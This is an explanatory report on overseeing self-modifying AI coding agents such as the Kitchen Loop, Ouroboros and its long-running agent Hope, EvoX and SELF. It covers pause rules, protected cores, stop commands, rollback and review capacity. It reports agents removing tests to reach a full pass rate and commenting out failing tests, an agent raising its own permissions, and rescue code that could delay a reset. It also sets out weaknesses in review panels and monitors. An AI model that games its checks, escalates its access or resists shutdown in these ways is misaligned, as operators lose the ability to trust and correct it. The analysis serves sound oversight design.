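### Rules for pausing the loop

The Kitchen Loop has five rules for slowing down or stopping:

| Trigger | Response | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| The regression tests fail in three rounds in a row | The loop pauses | Partly |
| An obviously bad planted signal gets past the checks | The operator gets a warning | No |
| A measure of quality falls for three rounds in a row | The operator gets a warning | No |
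| More than ten pull requests are waiting | The loop starts no new work until fewer than five are left | Yes |
| Ten rounds in a row produce no changes | The loop only monitors, and alerts a person | Yes |

Roy says automatic gates halt the loop when quality declines, but both fully automatic rules respond to the amount of work. The rules about quality either take effect only after repeated failures or depend on someone reading a warning. A full round on the trading framework takes 80 to 230 minutes, so three failed rounds could take from four hours to more than eleven. At KubeStellar's pace in June, six to eighteen more builds would have broken in that time. The loop should stop merging after the first failure when the fault is as clear as a program that doesn't compile.

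The rule about empty rounds did work. At one point every remaining task on the signals platform depended on changes to the trading framework, which was in a different repository. The loop recommended stopping instead of making up new tasks. Once those tasks were unblocked, it produced 14 pull requests in one batch.

Agents are worse at deciding that something isn't worth building. Roy also had three AI models debate designs and plans, and examined 23 of these debates. All 23 ended in agreement, and none concluded that the team should not build what was proposed. Roy sees this as a built-in bias towards action, and now requires the models to argue against a proposal before going ahead. A loop that generates its own tasks needs this step more than a team that gets its tasks from users, because no customer is waiting for the result.

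### What "zero regressions" measured

Roy reports that the 1,094 merged pull requests caused zero regressions (faults in something that used to work). Roy means only that the loop's regression tests detected none in code that the loop had merged. Roy's own system ran the tests and counted the results. An outsider with the tests and the project's history could repeat the count, Roy argues, but the report doesn't say that anyone has.

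Other parts of Roy's paper weaken the claim. When two changes affected the same lines, the models that combined them sometimes silently undid earlier work, and a person had to notice and restore it. Roy says this was the most common reason people intervened. A user who lost a working feature that way would call it a regression, even if the tests missed it.

The tests also did not always work, and a count of zero means little for rounds in which they could not have found a fault. For about 20 of the trading framework's 122 rounds, the demonstration strategies could not run properly because the test environment was missing an access key. On the signals platform, the loop spent at least five rounds testing a copy of the code that lacked the fixes it had just merged.

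Despite these gaps, the result has some value because the loop ran thousands of tests over many weeks. A better report would include the number of rounds in which the tests were able to fail. A team can find this out by occasionally planting a known fault in the program and checking whether the tests catch it. Roy does something like this for market signals. The same precaution on the trading framework would probably have exposed the missing key in the first round.

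### Whether the work accumulates

The agents in these systems start each session with no memory of the last one, so a long project could become a series of unrelated repairs. Huang, Liang and colleagues studied whether such agents can build on one another's work in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (2026). In their system, EvoX Genesis, an agent starts from the latest accepted version of the code, works on one folder, submits its change to a parent agent for review, and then ends. Later agents inherit only what is in the repository, including the tests and a file of notes for each folder.

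In one trial, 1,019 of these sessions built a compiler for the C programming language in about five days, for $44 in model fees. About 91.5% of the traceable sessions left commits in the final version's history, which shows that the system accepted their work, though later agents may have rewritten it. Repeated tests on a fixed set of 100 programs are stronger evidence. The compiler handled 61 of them at first, 93 after repairs, and the same 93 after a later revision.

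Progress was less steady in a second trial, in which agents built software for drawing 3D graphics in a web browser. Between two versions, the agents fixed 39 failing test pages in one set but broke five others. The researchers could count both because they kept the same pages throughout.

Huang and colleagues ran each trial once, so chance could have made the results better or worse than usual. People also set the goals, supplied outside tests and started each main phase.

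In a third trial, agents using a different model took over an existing compiler and eventually got it to pass all 1,820 tests in one collection. The collection had started with 1,870 tests, but the agents removed 50 and recorded their reasons, such as features the compiler didn't support. Some of those reasons may be good, but a 100% pass rate doesn't show the removals, so an overseer also needs to see the number of tests.

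## Letting software rewrite its own development machinery, and keeping a way to stop it

When the agents removed 50 tests from their compiler's test collection, they changed the standard for their own work. In the fullest form of built-in development, the files an agent may edit include the program that runs it, the instructions it starts with and the rules for accepting its changes. The danger is that one change can weaken the check applied to the next.

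Suppose every change to Readbetter, the newsletter converter, needs approval from three reviewer agents, and that number is set in a file that agents can edit. An agent proposes lowering it to one because reviews are slow, and all three reviewers agree. From then on, a single careless approval is enough to loosen the format check. The approval record would show no violations, because every change followed the rules in force when it merged.

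Ordinary bugs are easier to contain than faults in the development machinery. A faulty title converter produces bad e-books until someone repairs it, but the tests that could expose it still work. A fault in the machinery affects whatever comes after it. As *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out, updating an agent also changes the agent that will write later modifications.

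Small risks add up, too. If each accepted change had a one-in-a-thousand chance of weakening a check unnoticed, a system that accepted 1,000 independent changes would have about a 63% chance of at least one weakened check. The rate is invented, but the example shows how reliable the review of such changes has to be.

### Self-improving agents with a fixed referee

Researchers who build self-modifying agents often prevent the agents from changing how they are judged. An early example is the coding agent in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that looks for changes to itself that it can prove are improvements. The Darwin version tests changes instead. It keeps an archive of agents, picks some as parents and has each parent modify its own code to produce a new agent. The agents can't modify the code that maintains the archive and picks the parents,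 although the researchers suggest that future versions might.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several related systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, for example, scores whole lineages of agents, because an agent that does well on current tests may still produce poor successors.

The check on self-rewriting software can be very strict when the task has a definite answer. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite themselves to get better at proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A rewritten agent must first run successfully, but only a fixed program that runs Lean can mark a theorem as solved. Most commercial software has no such check, because no program can determine, for example, whether an email client is pleasant to use.

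The research agent in *Infinity Machine* (2026) has an editable "genome", which contains anything the agent might have a legitimate reason to change, such as its prompts, tools and notes. A fixed "kernel" contains the budget, the means of rollback, and anything that would let the agent change its own grade. The kernel also records which tools the agent used, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's account.

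This rule is a good starting point, but some files fit both descriptions. An agent might have a sound reason to improve its reviewers' instructions, but doing so would also change its grade. Ouroboros, the coding agent that edits its own program, faces this conflict.

### Ouroboros: a fixed launcher and an editable agent

The first version of Ouroboros appeared in February 2026 and went through more than 30 cycles of self-directed change in its first 24 hours, according to Razzhigaev and colleagues. In the current design, the agent can change most of its own code, including the logic for reviewing changes, but a fixed launcher starts the agent, supervises its processes and carries out the emergency stop.

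A change can begin in two ways. In "free evolution", the agent's task is to improve itself. It inspects its program, then chooses and makes a change, and finishing one cycle can schedule the next. The agent can also notice a fault during ordinary work, record it and decide later whether to repair it.

The owner has three permission modes. "Light" blocks edits to the agent's repository, "advanced" allows edits only to unprotected files, and "pro" also allows edits to protected files if they pass review. In April the protected files included the safety files, the build scripts and the version control code.

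The modes protect the core only if the agent can't choose its own mode. In April the developers closed a gap that had let the agent raise its own permissions.

Another protected file is the "constitution", a set of numbered principles that the agent reloads from disk for every task and reviewers use as their standard. The project's summary describes the agent as "a becoming personality" and memory loss as "partial death". The constitution also states that the operator may always shut the agent down, and that no argument based on the constitution may delay this. A model could give too much weight to the language about personality and death and too little to the shutdown rule, which is a good reason for a stop command that works however the model interprets the text.

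### From an edit to a commit

An edit to Ouroboros's own program goes through these steps, as Razzhigaev and colleagues describe them:

1. Ordinary programs run preliminary checks on things like the version number and the size of the code.
2. The system computes a fingerprint of the proposed change. This is a short code derived from the exact text, so altering the text would alter the fingerprint.
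3. A panel of AI models reviews the change and can block it. If too few reviewers respond, the result can't count as a clean pass.
4. If the owner has selected the "max" context setting, another reviewer considers the change against the whole repository. The "low" setting skips this step.
5. The system computes the fingerprint again. If it no longer matches, the change was altered during the review, and the commit is cancelled.
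6. If everything matches, the system commits the change, and the new code runs later tasks.

Without the second fingerprint, an agent could submit a harmless edit, wait for approval and then swap in a different one. The fingerprints show that the reviewers saw the text that was committed, but not that they understood it.

The panel adds more protection when its members differ more. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a certain kind of harmful change 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if they all make the same mistakes, all three will miss it 20% of the time. In April, an owner with access to only one supplier could end up with a panel of two different models, or even the same model three times. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may also share blind spots with the agent whose work they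 judge.

A separate AI check covers the agent's use of unfamiliar tools. According to the April documentation, if no model was available to run this check, the system could show a warning and let the action go ahead, although its fixed restrictions still applied. An overseer should find out what happens when each check can't run, since an agent may be able to disable one by accident.

### Hope's 161 days

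Hope is the longest-running Ouroboros agent with a public record. By 6 August 2026 it had run for 161 days and dealt with about 3,600 people through seven channels, including Telegram, Discord, voice calls and email. Its model fees came to $110,600, or nearly $700 a day. People could report faults and suggest features, but Hope decided which suggestions to pursue. A public message could not directly trigger a commit, a restart or a command on Hope's machine.

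The record lists 1,085 commits that changed Hope's program. The agent wrote 94.2% of commits. The record also lists 1,522 reviewed attempts at self-modification and a "recent" block rate of 63.5%. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't say what period "recent" covers, so that rate can't be used to calculate how many of the 1,522 attempts were blocked.

The block rate suggests that the panel didn't simply approve whatever it received. But it doesn't measure how many harmful changes got through, and a high rate could mean strict reviewers, poor proposals or both. A better test would be to have people examine a random sample of accepted commits, or to plant known faults among the proposals, as Roy did with market signals.

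Razzhigaev and colleagues describe two repairs in detail. In the first, people noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice. The agent found the cause and added a guard against exact duplicates. In the second, Hope found that its in-depth reviews of its own code kept failing because they sent the model more text than it could take in, not because the model was unavailable, which had seemed to be the cause. Hope replaced the code that assembled this text with a version that ranks files by how closely they connect to the rest of the program, so that the most central ones stay in the review.

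The second repair changed part of the machinery that inspects Hope. It was probably an improvement, since a review that always fails catches nothing. But this kind of ranking can push less connected files out of the review, even though a small, rarely used file may contain something dangerous. Anyone approving the repair would have wanted to see which files the new version tended to omit.

The constitution tells Hope to fix whole classes of error instead of single cases. Its register lists 40 classes of fault and 659 recurrences, an average of about 16 per class. These totals don't separate recurrences before a repair from those after it, so they can't show whether the repairs lasted.

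Ouroboros's benchmark results don't show whether self-modification helps either. It scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, which was the highest result reported at the time. But the developers turned self-modification off during the test and didn't compare the result with an earlier version of the harness. Hope's program had also developed separately from the version they tested. Hope is a single lineage, as its developers note, so another copy with the same starting point might have improved faster or gone badly wrong.

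### The stop command and the deleted files

Hope's operator can use a private channel to assign tasks, choose models, set the budget and send `/panic`. The supervisor reads this command before the agent does and ends all the agent's processes, including any the agent has started, so the shutdown doesn't depend on the model's compliance. The agent also can't raise its spending limit with its ordinary tools.

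An operator can use an emergency stop for a reason nobody foresaw, whereas the Kitchen Loop's pause rules respond to things like failed tests and long queues.

Razzhigaev and colleagues report no recorded case in which Hope resisted a shutdown. They don't say how many times anyone tried to shut it down, or whether it was in the middle of a task, so this is reassuring but weak evidence. The design of the shutdown command is stronger evidence that Hope can be stopped, because the command doesn't require the agent's cooperation.

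Hope once came close to losing work, when nearly all the files in a working copy were deleted before the changes in it had been committed. Rollback could not have recovered those changes, because version control only restores committed changes. A rescue mechanism already in the system started up before the operator reset it.

The mechanism was useful here, but a harmless feature like this could turn into resistance. If the agent can rewrite its rescue code, a later version might delay a reset to save more of its work. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore say that the agent's means of preserving its work may evolve, but the operator's power to halt, replace or roll back the system must not. The supervisor could allow a few seconds for a backup, then stop the agent even if the backup hasn't finished.

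### SELF: users change the program within its maker's limits

The other system, SELF, lets users change a program they didn't write. Dong and colleagues, at Siemens and Saarland University, added it to Mailspring, an open-source email program. A user might ask for a way to hide folders in the sidebar, and the program changes its own source code to provide one.

The process runs as follows:

1. The user describes the change in ordinary language, in a panel inside Mailspring.
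2. One agent studies the request and the code, without permission to edit anything. It asks about anything unclear and decides whether the request is within the limits set by the program's maker.
3. If so, a second agent writes the change on a separate branch. It has no command line or internet access, and a separate program inspects every edit before applying it.
4. SELF runs Mailspring's full set of tests. If the change fails, the agent gets up to ten rounds of repair.
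5. SELF saves the accepted version, briefly tests that it starts and switches Mailspring over to it. The user never sees any code but can undo the latest change.

The prototype by Fahim and colleagues is more limited. It writes missing functions while a program is running but doesn't restructure existing code, so a bad addition should be easier to remove. However, it couldn't have hidden Mailspring's folders if that required rewriting the sidebar.

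SELF limits what a change can be for and which code it can touch. A change must suit an email program, so features for stealing passwords or extracting mail in bulk are forbidden. The agent may edit the code for Mailspring's screens and features, along with related tests. It can't edit the part that exchanges mail with servers, the program's main process, the list of outside libraries, the build and test machinery, or SELF itself. If a tool needed for checking is missing or broken, the change fails, which is safer than showing a warning and carrying on.

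Mailspring's existing code broke the new security rules in 184 places, and agents kept getting stuck on violations they hadn't caused and weren't allowed to fix. The researchers changed the check to count only new violations. This was a reasonable decision by the people responsible for the acceptance rule, but it loosened the rule in a way that an agent might propose for itself.

### What happened to 28 requests

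Dong and colleagues tested SELF on 28 requests. Fifteen were the most popular suitable requests from Mailspring's forum, eight were forum requests that its maintainers had rejected, and five were hostile requests that the researchers wrote.

| Source | Requests | Rejected | Timed out | Implemented | Worked as requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular on the forum | 15 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Turned down by maintainers | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
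| Hostile | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 15 | 1 | 12 | 10 |

All 15 rejections were as intended. Ten of the rejected requests were legitimate but required changes to protected parts, and the other five were hostile. The 12 implemented changes took a median of seven minutes from request to running program.

SELF rejected each hostile request within 24 seconds. One request was for a setting that would turn off the security checks on changes. If the first agent had accepted it, the program that inspects edits should still have blocked changes to SELF's protected files. This combination is much harder to get past than two models giving similar opinions, because the two barriers are of different kinds.

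Five requests are too few to show that SELF can withstand attack, and their aims were undisguised. One was to mine cryptocurrency, and another was to send fake Microsoft login pages. An attacker could instead request a useful feature that secretly copies messages to another address. Dong and colleagues warn that accepted code can still use Mailspring's own functions for network requests and account data, so their checks reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

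Two changes passed all the tests but worked only partly. One let users choose a notification sound, but Mailspring's security settings blocked the sound file. The agent's tests missed this because they only simulated playing the file. The other added a simple way to format text, but tables and some other features didn't work. In both cases, the agent's tests relied on the same assumptions as its code.

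SELF's strict limits also kept users from getting features they wanted. The five forum requests it rejected had received 268 of the 413 votes, or 65%. The most popular, with 178 votes, was an option to turn off the grouping of messages into conversations. It would have required changes to the protected mail-handling code, even though it looks like a small change to the screen. The maker could open some of that code to agents or have developers build the feature.

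Technical limits didn't ensure that a permitted feature was worth having. One user wanted a button to check for new mail, which the maintainers had turned down because new mail already arrives automatically. SELF built the button, and pressing it had no visible effect.

Each trial began with a fresh copy of Mailspring, so the results don't show what happens as changes accumulate. Seven of the 12 implemented changes edited the same settings file, which suggests a user who wanted several might soon run into conflicts. A long trial would also show whether small, permitted changes could add up to something that SELF would have rejected as a single request.

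### Where each system draws the protected core

The protected core consists of the governing files and programs that an agent can't change by its ordinary means. Ouroboros and SELF draw it in different places:

| Control | Ouroboros | SELF in Mailspring |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The supervisor acts before the agent sees the command | Mailspring starts and supervises the separate process that manages changes |
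| Budget | An outside limit on spending | Ten minutes to write a change and ten rounds of repair |
| Credentials | The owner enters access keys and approves their use by add-ons | The process that manages changes needs no email passwords |
| Acceptance rule | In the agent's repository; protected files are open to reviewed edits in pro mode | Set by the maker and closed to the agent, apart from some tests |
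| Rollback | A separate recovery path restores an earlier reviewed version | SELF switches back to an earlier accepted version |

SELF and Ouroboros differ mainly in how they handle the acceptance rule. SELF leaves its development machinery for the maker to manage, so it isn't the fullest form of built-in development. In Ouroboros's pro mode, the agent can propose a change to a protected rule, and the current reviewers decide whether to accept it. If they mistakenly accept a weaker rule even once, it will apply to later proposals. An owner who selects this mode should have another check that the agent's commits can't alter.

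SELF's boundary also has a weak point. The agent can't change the machinery that runs Mailspring's tests, but it can edit tests related to the code it is working on. It could therefore comment out failing tests, as Spotify's agents did, though Dong and colleagues don't report this happening in SELF. A simple remedy would be to run the original tests from a copy the agent can't write to, alongside any new tests it adds.

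### Five controls to keep out of the agent's reach

A control belongs in the protected core if the agent could change it for the worse without anyone noticing, and that change would make other mistakes hard to detect, stop or repair. Five controls meet this test, and the agent shouldn't be able to change them.

An agent that can edit its own stop command might accidentally break it during a repair, and the operator would discover this only in an emergency. The command should end the agent's processes and prevent scheduled jobs from starting new ones. Operators should also test it while the agent is busy, because a command that stops an idle agent may miss helpers that a busy one has started.

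A fault that makes an agent repeat a task can run up charges overnight. If the agent can raise its own spending limit, it may do so to finish the task. The limit should be enforced on the account that pays the supplier, so that it still applies if the agent switches to a more expensive model.

An agent's credentials, such as passwords and access keys, determine what it can do outside its own program. An agent with an administrator's key could turn off required checks or delete backups without editing any protected file. GitHub's method would prevent this by keeping keys in separate programs that pass on the agent's requests, provided those programs can refuse requests that aren't permitted.

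**The acceptance rule** includes the required tests, the number and choice of reviewers, and the list of protected files. The list has to include itself, or an agent could remove a file from it in one change and edit that file in the next.

Operators who roll back to an earlier version need to know it is genuine, so the agent must not be able to rewrite the history or delete old versions. The agent also shouldn't be free to start a rollback itself. Ouroboros lets earlier reviewed versions be restored without new review, which speeds up recovery, but an agent that could do this at will could bring back a version that lacks a recent security fix.

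An agent may still be able to reach these controls after they are moved to another folder or repository if it can run commands on the same machine under the same user account. In some early benchmark runs of Ouroboros, the agent could leave files on the operator's real desktop. Razzhigaev and colleagues corrected the fault but note that full isolation takes more than rules about file locations. A separate user account is better, and a separate machine or service is better still. KubeStellar, by contrast, had a limit on merges that nothing outside the repository enforced.

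The drawback of a fixed core is that an agent can't change a bad rule in it, though the agent may be the first to notice the problem. A rule can block good work, as happened with SELF's 184 old violations. The agent can still propose a better rule, as long as a person installs it by a route that the agent can't use. Before switching, the team could run the old and new rules on the same collection of good and bad changes to see whether the new rule accepts any bad changes that the old one caught.

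The core should also be small, because people have to understand it well enough to notice when something is missing. They can't do that for Hope's 175,755 lines of code, but they might for a launcher, a short list of protected files and a few required checks.

### What rollback cannot undo

Suppose change 100 weakens a check, and the team discovers this after change 140. Reversing change 100 restores the check, but the 40 later changes never went through it. The team can return to version 99 and lose all 40, or apply the restored check to each of them. The second option keeps the good changes but takes longer, and some of the 40 may depend on one another.

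An agent's memory may survive a rollback as well. Ouroboros keeps its working memory and knowledge in a separate folder from its code repository, so restoring last week's code would leave this week's notes in place. If those notes included a false lesson, for example that a particular check could be ignored, the restored program might read it and repeat the mistake. Operators need dated copies of the memory so that they can restore it along with the code.

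Users' data raises a similar problem. Dong and colleagues note that SELF's rollback restores the software but may not reverse changes to stored data or effects outside the program. For example, if a faulty new feature deleted messages, returning to the old version of Mailspring would stop further deletions but might not bring the messages back. Nobody could take back messages the feature had sent, money an agent had spent, or secrets it had revealed.

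The order of recovery therefore matters. After a serious fault in a self-modifying system, operators could proceed like this:

1. Stop the agent and prevent it from restarting.
2. Withdraw its access keys, in case another process is still using them.
3. Copy the logs, the agent's memory and any uncommitted work, so that recovery doesn't destroy the evidence.
4. Find the last version accepted before the fault entered the machinery, and restore it along with a matching copy of the memory.
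5. Check each later change under the restored rules before bringing it back.
6. Trace what the agent did outside the codebase. This may mean restoring data from backups, replacing exposed passwords and telling the people affected.

Some actions need a barrier beforehand because the last step can't fully repair the harm they cause. For example, Readbetter could hold new e-books for ten minutes before sending them to customers, and a stop command during that time would prevent the harm altogether.

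## Reviewing AI-written changes when there are more than people can read

Whether people can read everything that agents write depends on how many changes arrive and how long each takes to read. OpenAI's team began with three engineers, who each got about 3.5 pull requests merged a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 10.5 would take about 2.6 hours a day, or 53 minutes per engineer. Cursor's browser project peaked at 1,000 commits an hour. Even at five minutes per commit, keeping up with that rate would take about 83 reviewers working without pause. Sustaining it around the clock for a week would take 350 people working 40 hours each.

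OpenAI's engineers could have read everything if each pull request took 15 minutes to review, but that may be too short. Their repository reached about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of nearly 670 lines each. At a careful 400 lines an hour, a pull request of that size would take 100 minutes to review, and a day's worth would take 17.5 hours. Documentation is faster to read than code, so the real times are probably lower, but review time clearly depends as much on the size of each change as on the number of changes.

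Ordinary companies are now reaching rates like Cursor's. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, 2026) reports that changes to Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. Spending five minutes reviewing each change would take more than 300 people working eight hours a day.

### What happened when one company doubled its output

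In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than tripled. Automated review filled most of the gap:

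| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but a merge gate that requires only an approval lets a change through whether the reviewer read it carefully or only glanced at it.

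The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain. The company may also have given its AI tools the safer work. Because review changed for everyone at about the same time, the study can't show whether the automated reviewers made up for the reduced human review or whether human review had been catching few problems.

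Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites less reassuring data on 22,000 developers, collected as their teams went from low to high use of AI. The data come from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, the median review took 441.5% longer, and merges with no review rose by 31.3%. Osmani finds the last figure the hardest to dismiss, because nobody decided to stop reviewing. But without a starting point, it could mean a rise from 10% of merges to 13% or from 50% to 66%. The Faros results and the flat rate of reversals can both be true, since a team may repair an incident without reversing the change that caused it. A team assessing its own review should therefore count both incidents and reversals.

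AI-written changes also seem to take longer to review. In a study by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code.

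### Where the 90.6% figure comes from

In the Kitchen Loop paper, Roy writes that 90.6% of agents' pull requests receive "zero human review". The figure comes from *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026), which measured only recorded review comments. Of 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to popular open-source projects by August 2025, 90.6% had no such comments from either a person or a bot. That share would include any change that a maintainer read and approved without writing anything.

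The figure also depends heavily on one agent, Codex, which wrote 65% of the pull requests. Of those, 98.2% had no comments. For the other four agents together, the share works out to about 77%.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted reviews instead of comments on 33,596 agent pull requests from the same dataset. It found no recorded review for 61.4% of them, and only agents had reviewed another 7,625. At least one person took part in reviewing 5,350, or 16%, which leaves 84% with no human review on record. That is not far from Roy's claim, although maintainers may have looked at some without leaving a record, and the person who gave the agent its task may have read the result before submitting it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review, and suggests that many were easy tasks.

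*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides newer data from 2,135 open repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. It counts a pull request as reviewed only if a person other than the author formally reviewed it. About 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use met this standard throughout the period. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it.

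The rate fell below 30% among "fleet operators", the study's term for the contributors who automate the most. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any use of AI, so agents explain only part of the low figure. A manager worried about unread code might learn more from a list of the people who merge the most than from a count of changes labelled as AI-written.

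### Choosing what people read

The table compares five ways to allocate reviewers' time on a hypothetical team whose agents make 1,000 changes a day. Of these changes, 50 are risky and 20 alter governing files. Each review takes 15 minutes, or 30 if the change alters a governing file.

| Approach | Daily cost | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Read every change | 250 hours | A person has a chance to catch any visible fault |
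| Read the risky changes | 12.5 hours | Attention goes where a mistake would do most harm |
| Read a random 50 | 12.5 hours | It shows how often bad changes get through |
| Have agents review everything | About $20,000 | It covers every change, at any hour |
| Read changes to governing files | 10 hours | It protects the checks on all the other changes |

Reading everything can still work for one careful person. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a small computer that starts Claude Code five times a day to sort issues, repair broken builds and write features. An agent may open a pull request only after a separate AI reviewer finds no more faults in the change. The reviewer sees only the changed lines, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote them, because a model that reviews its own work in the same session mostly agrees with itself. The agents use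 an account that can't approve or merge anything. Holloran gets a review request only after the pull request's checks pass. Each pull request includes a list of the review findings that the agent skipped, with reasons, which Holloran reads first.

One run in November opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. At 15 minutes each, 33 reviews would take more than eight hours, so most were probably much quicker. After five months a person still approves every change, but probably without reading each one closely. Holloran doesn't report how many faults the reviews missed.

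Reading by risk means that people read only the riskier changes. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes leaving style, routine bugs and added tests to Claude, while people handle legal questions, security-sensitive code and matters of product taste. It is hard to decide which changes are risky. A one-line edit to a time limit may look trivial and still stop every payment. If a model sorts the changes, no person will read the risky ones it mistakes for safe.

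A random sample can reveal such mistakes, though it catches few faults directly. If ten of the day's 1,000 changes are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. But after 20 days the reviewer will have read 1,000 changes. If ten of those were harmful, the share of all changes that are harmful is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, and the team can judge whether that is acceptable. A team that uses risk to choose which changes to read should therefore also sample the ones it has classed as safe.

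### How Anthropic reviews Claude Code

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team's aim is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without any rise in reversals or incidents. Wang and colleagues describe the usual path of a change:

1. Before the pull request, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the change without having seen the first agent's session.
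2. On the pull request, CI runs the required checks. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review covers security. Any open finding blocks the merge.
3. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from no one, one person or two. Changes to some files always need a person.
4. The system runs the checks again on the latest main version with the change added.
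5. Anthropic's staff use the new version before customers do, and the team can turn off a faulty feature or reverse the change.

From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to reverse fell by over 40%. This is encouraging, but the number of reversals can rise even when the share falls. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, there would have been 20% more reversals. People also have to notice a fault before they can reverse the change that caused it, and they now read less of the code. The team tracks incidents for this reason, but the figures it gives for the summer cover only reversals.

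InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the AI reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change, and that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. InfoQ's summary also mentions a control that the team says it does not yet have, but doesn't name it. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to reconsider the approach. The team also turns past incidents into tests of the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score improves.

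OpenAI's team relies even more on agents. Lopopolo describes a loop in which Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, answers their comments and repeats this until they all approve. It is risky to make their approval the only limit on the loop, because reviewers that always find something can keep it going for 50 rounds, and an agent that needs their approval may learn to write whatever they accept. Lopopolo gives no figures for how many faults the agents miss, so the team's results don't show how reliable this kind of review is.

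### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistakes

One argument for reviewer agents is that people read less carefully as they tire, while an agent reads the last change of the day as closely as the first. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says that output per engineer at the company had grown by 200% in a year, and that customers reported many pull requests being skimmed rather than read closely. The service it introduces generally costs $15 to $25 per pull request, about the price of 15 minutes from an engineer who costs $80 an hour. According to Anthropic's documentation, the service's findings neither approve nor block a change by default, so customers have to decide whether a finding should stop a merge, as the Claude Code team has decided it should.

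More agents don't help much if they all overlook the same things, as the earlier arithmetic for Hope's review panel showed. Every reviewer in Anthropic's account is Claude, and paddo argues that five copies of Claude will share any blind spot that one has. In paddo's tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one change in all four attempts, while a Gemini model passed them every time. On another change, every model failed, including those from other companies.

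In everyday work, paddo has a model from a different company review changes after Claude. Over five weeks, 51 of these reviews covered a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those 51 found a serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice, and another let a user read someone else's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, and Claude rejected those after checking them against the code.

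These numbers probably overstate the benefit. Twelve of the 29 reviews came from a single pull request, and some of the bugs were added after Claude's review. paddo also didn't have Claude review the changes again, and a second Claude review might have caught some of the same bugs. The repeated failures in the controlled tests are better evidence that each model has its own blind spots. Since a second model costs little, a team can try one on a few dozen old changes with known faults and see which ones it catches that the first model missed.

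Bronsdon (2026) goes further in *My Robot Army*, arguing that people should stop reading code unless the software is truly critical. Bronsdon's agents run quick checks first, then get a review from a different family of models, and must give evidence for every finding. Another model examines the evidence, and Bronsdon asks that model about exceptions. This works best when the evidence comes from a source the agents can't influence, such as an account balance. Otherwise the person sees only what the agents chose to test. Roy's 38 passing tests, for example, would have looked like good evidence even though the service could not run a single job.

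### Reading the rules instead of the code

In outside-driven development, an agent's pull request usually contains only changes to the program and its tests, because most of the rules are kept elsewhere. In built-in development, a single pull request can both fix a bug and change the standard for fixing bugs. A reviewer skimming 600 lines may see a changed number in a settings file and not realize that it changes the standard.

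That number can matter more than everything else in the pull request, because it applies to every later change. If Readbetter's agents make 50 changes a day and one edit makes the format check skip titles, about 1,500 changes will go through the weaker check within a month. When one of Anthropic's agents discovers a new class of bug, the company updates the instruction file so that future code avoids it. A wrong instruction would affect just as much code. Holloran's agents have written 98 notes about past failures, some of which correct earlier notes. Any run that used a faulty note before it was corrected would have started with a false lesson.

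Reviewing governing files is also a good use of limited attention because they are usually few and short. A person can read every change to 30 files even if they can't read a million lines of code.

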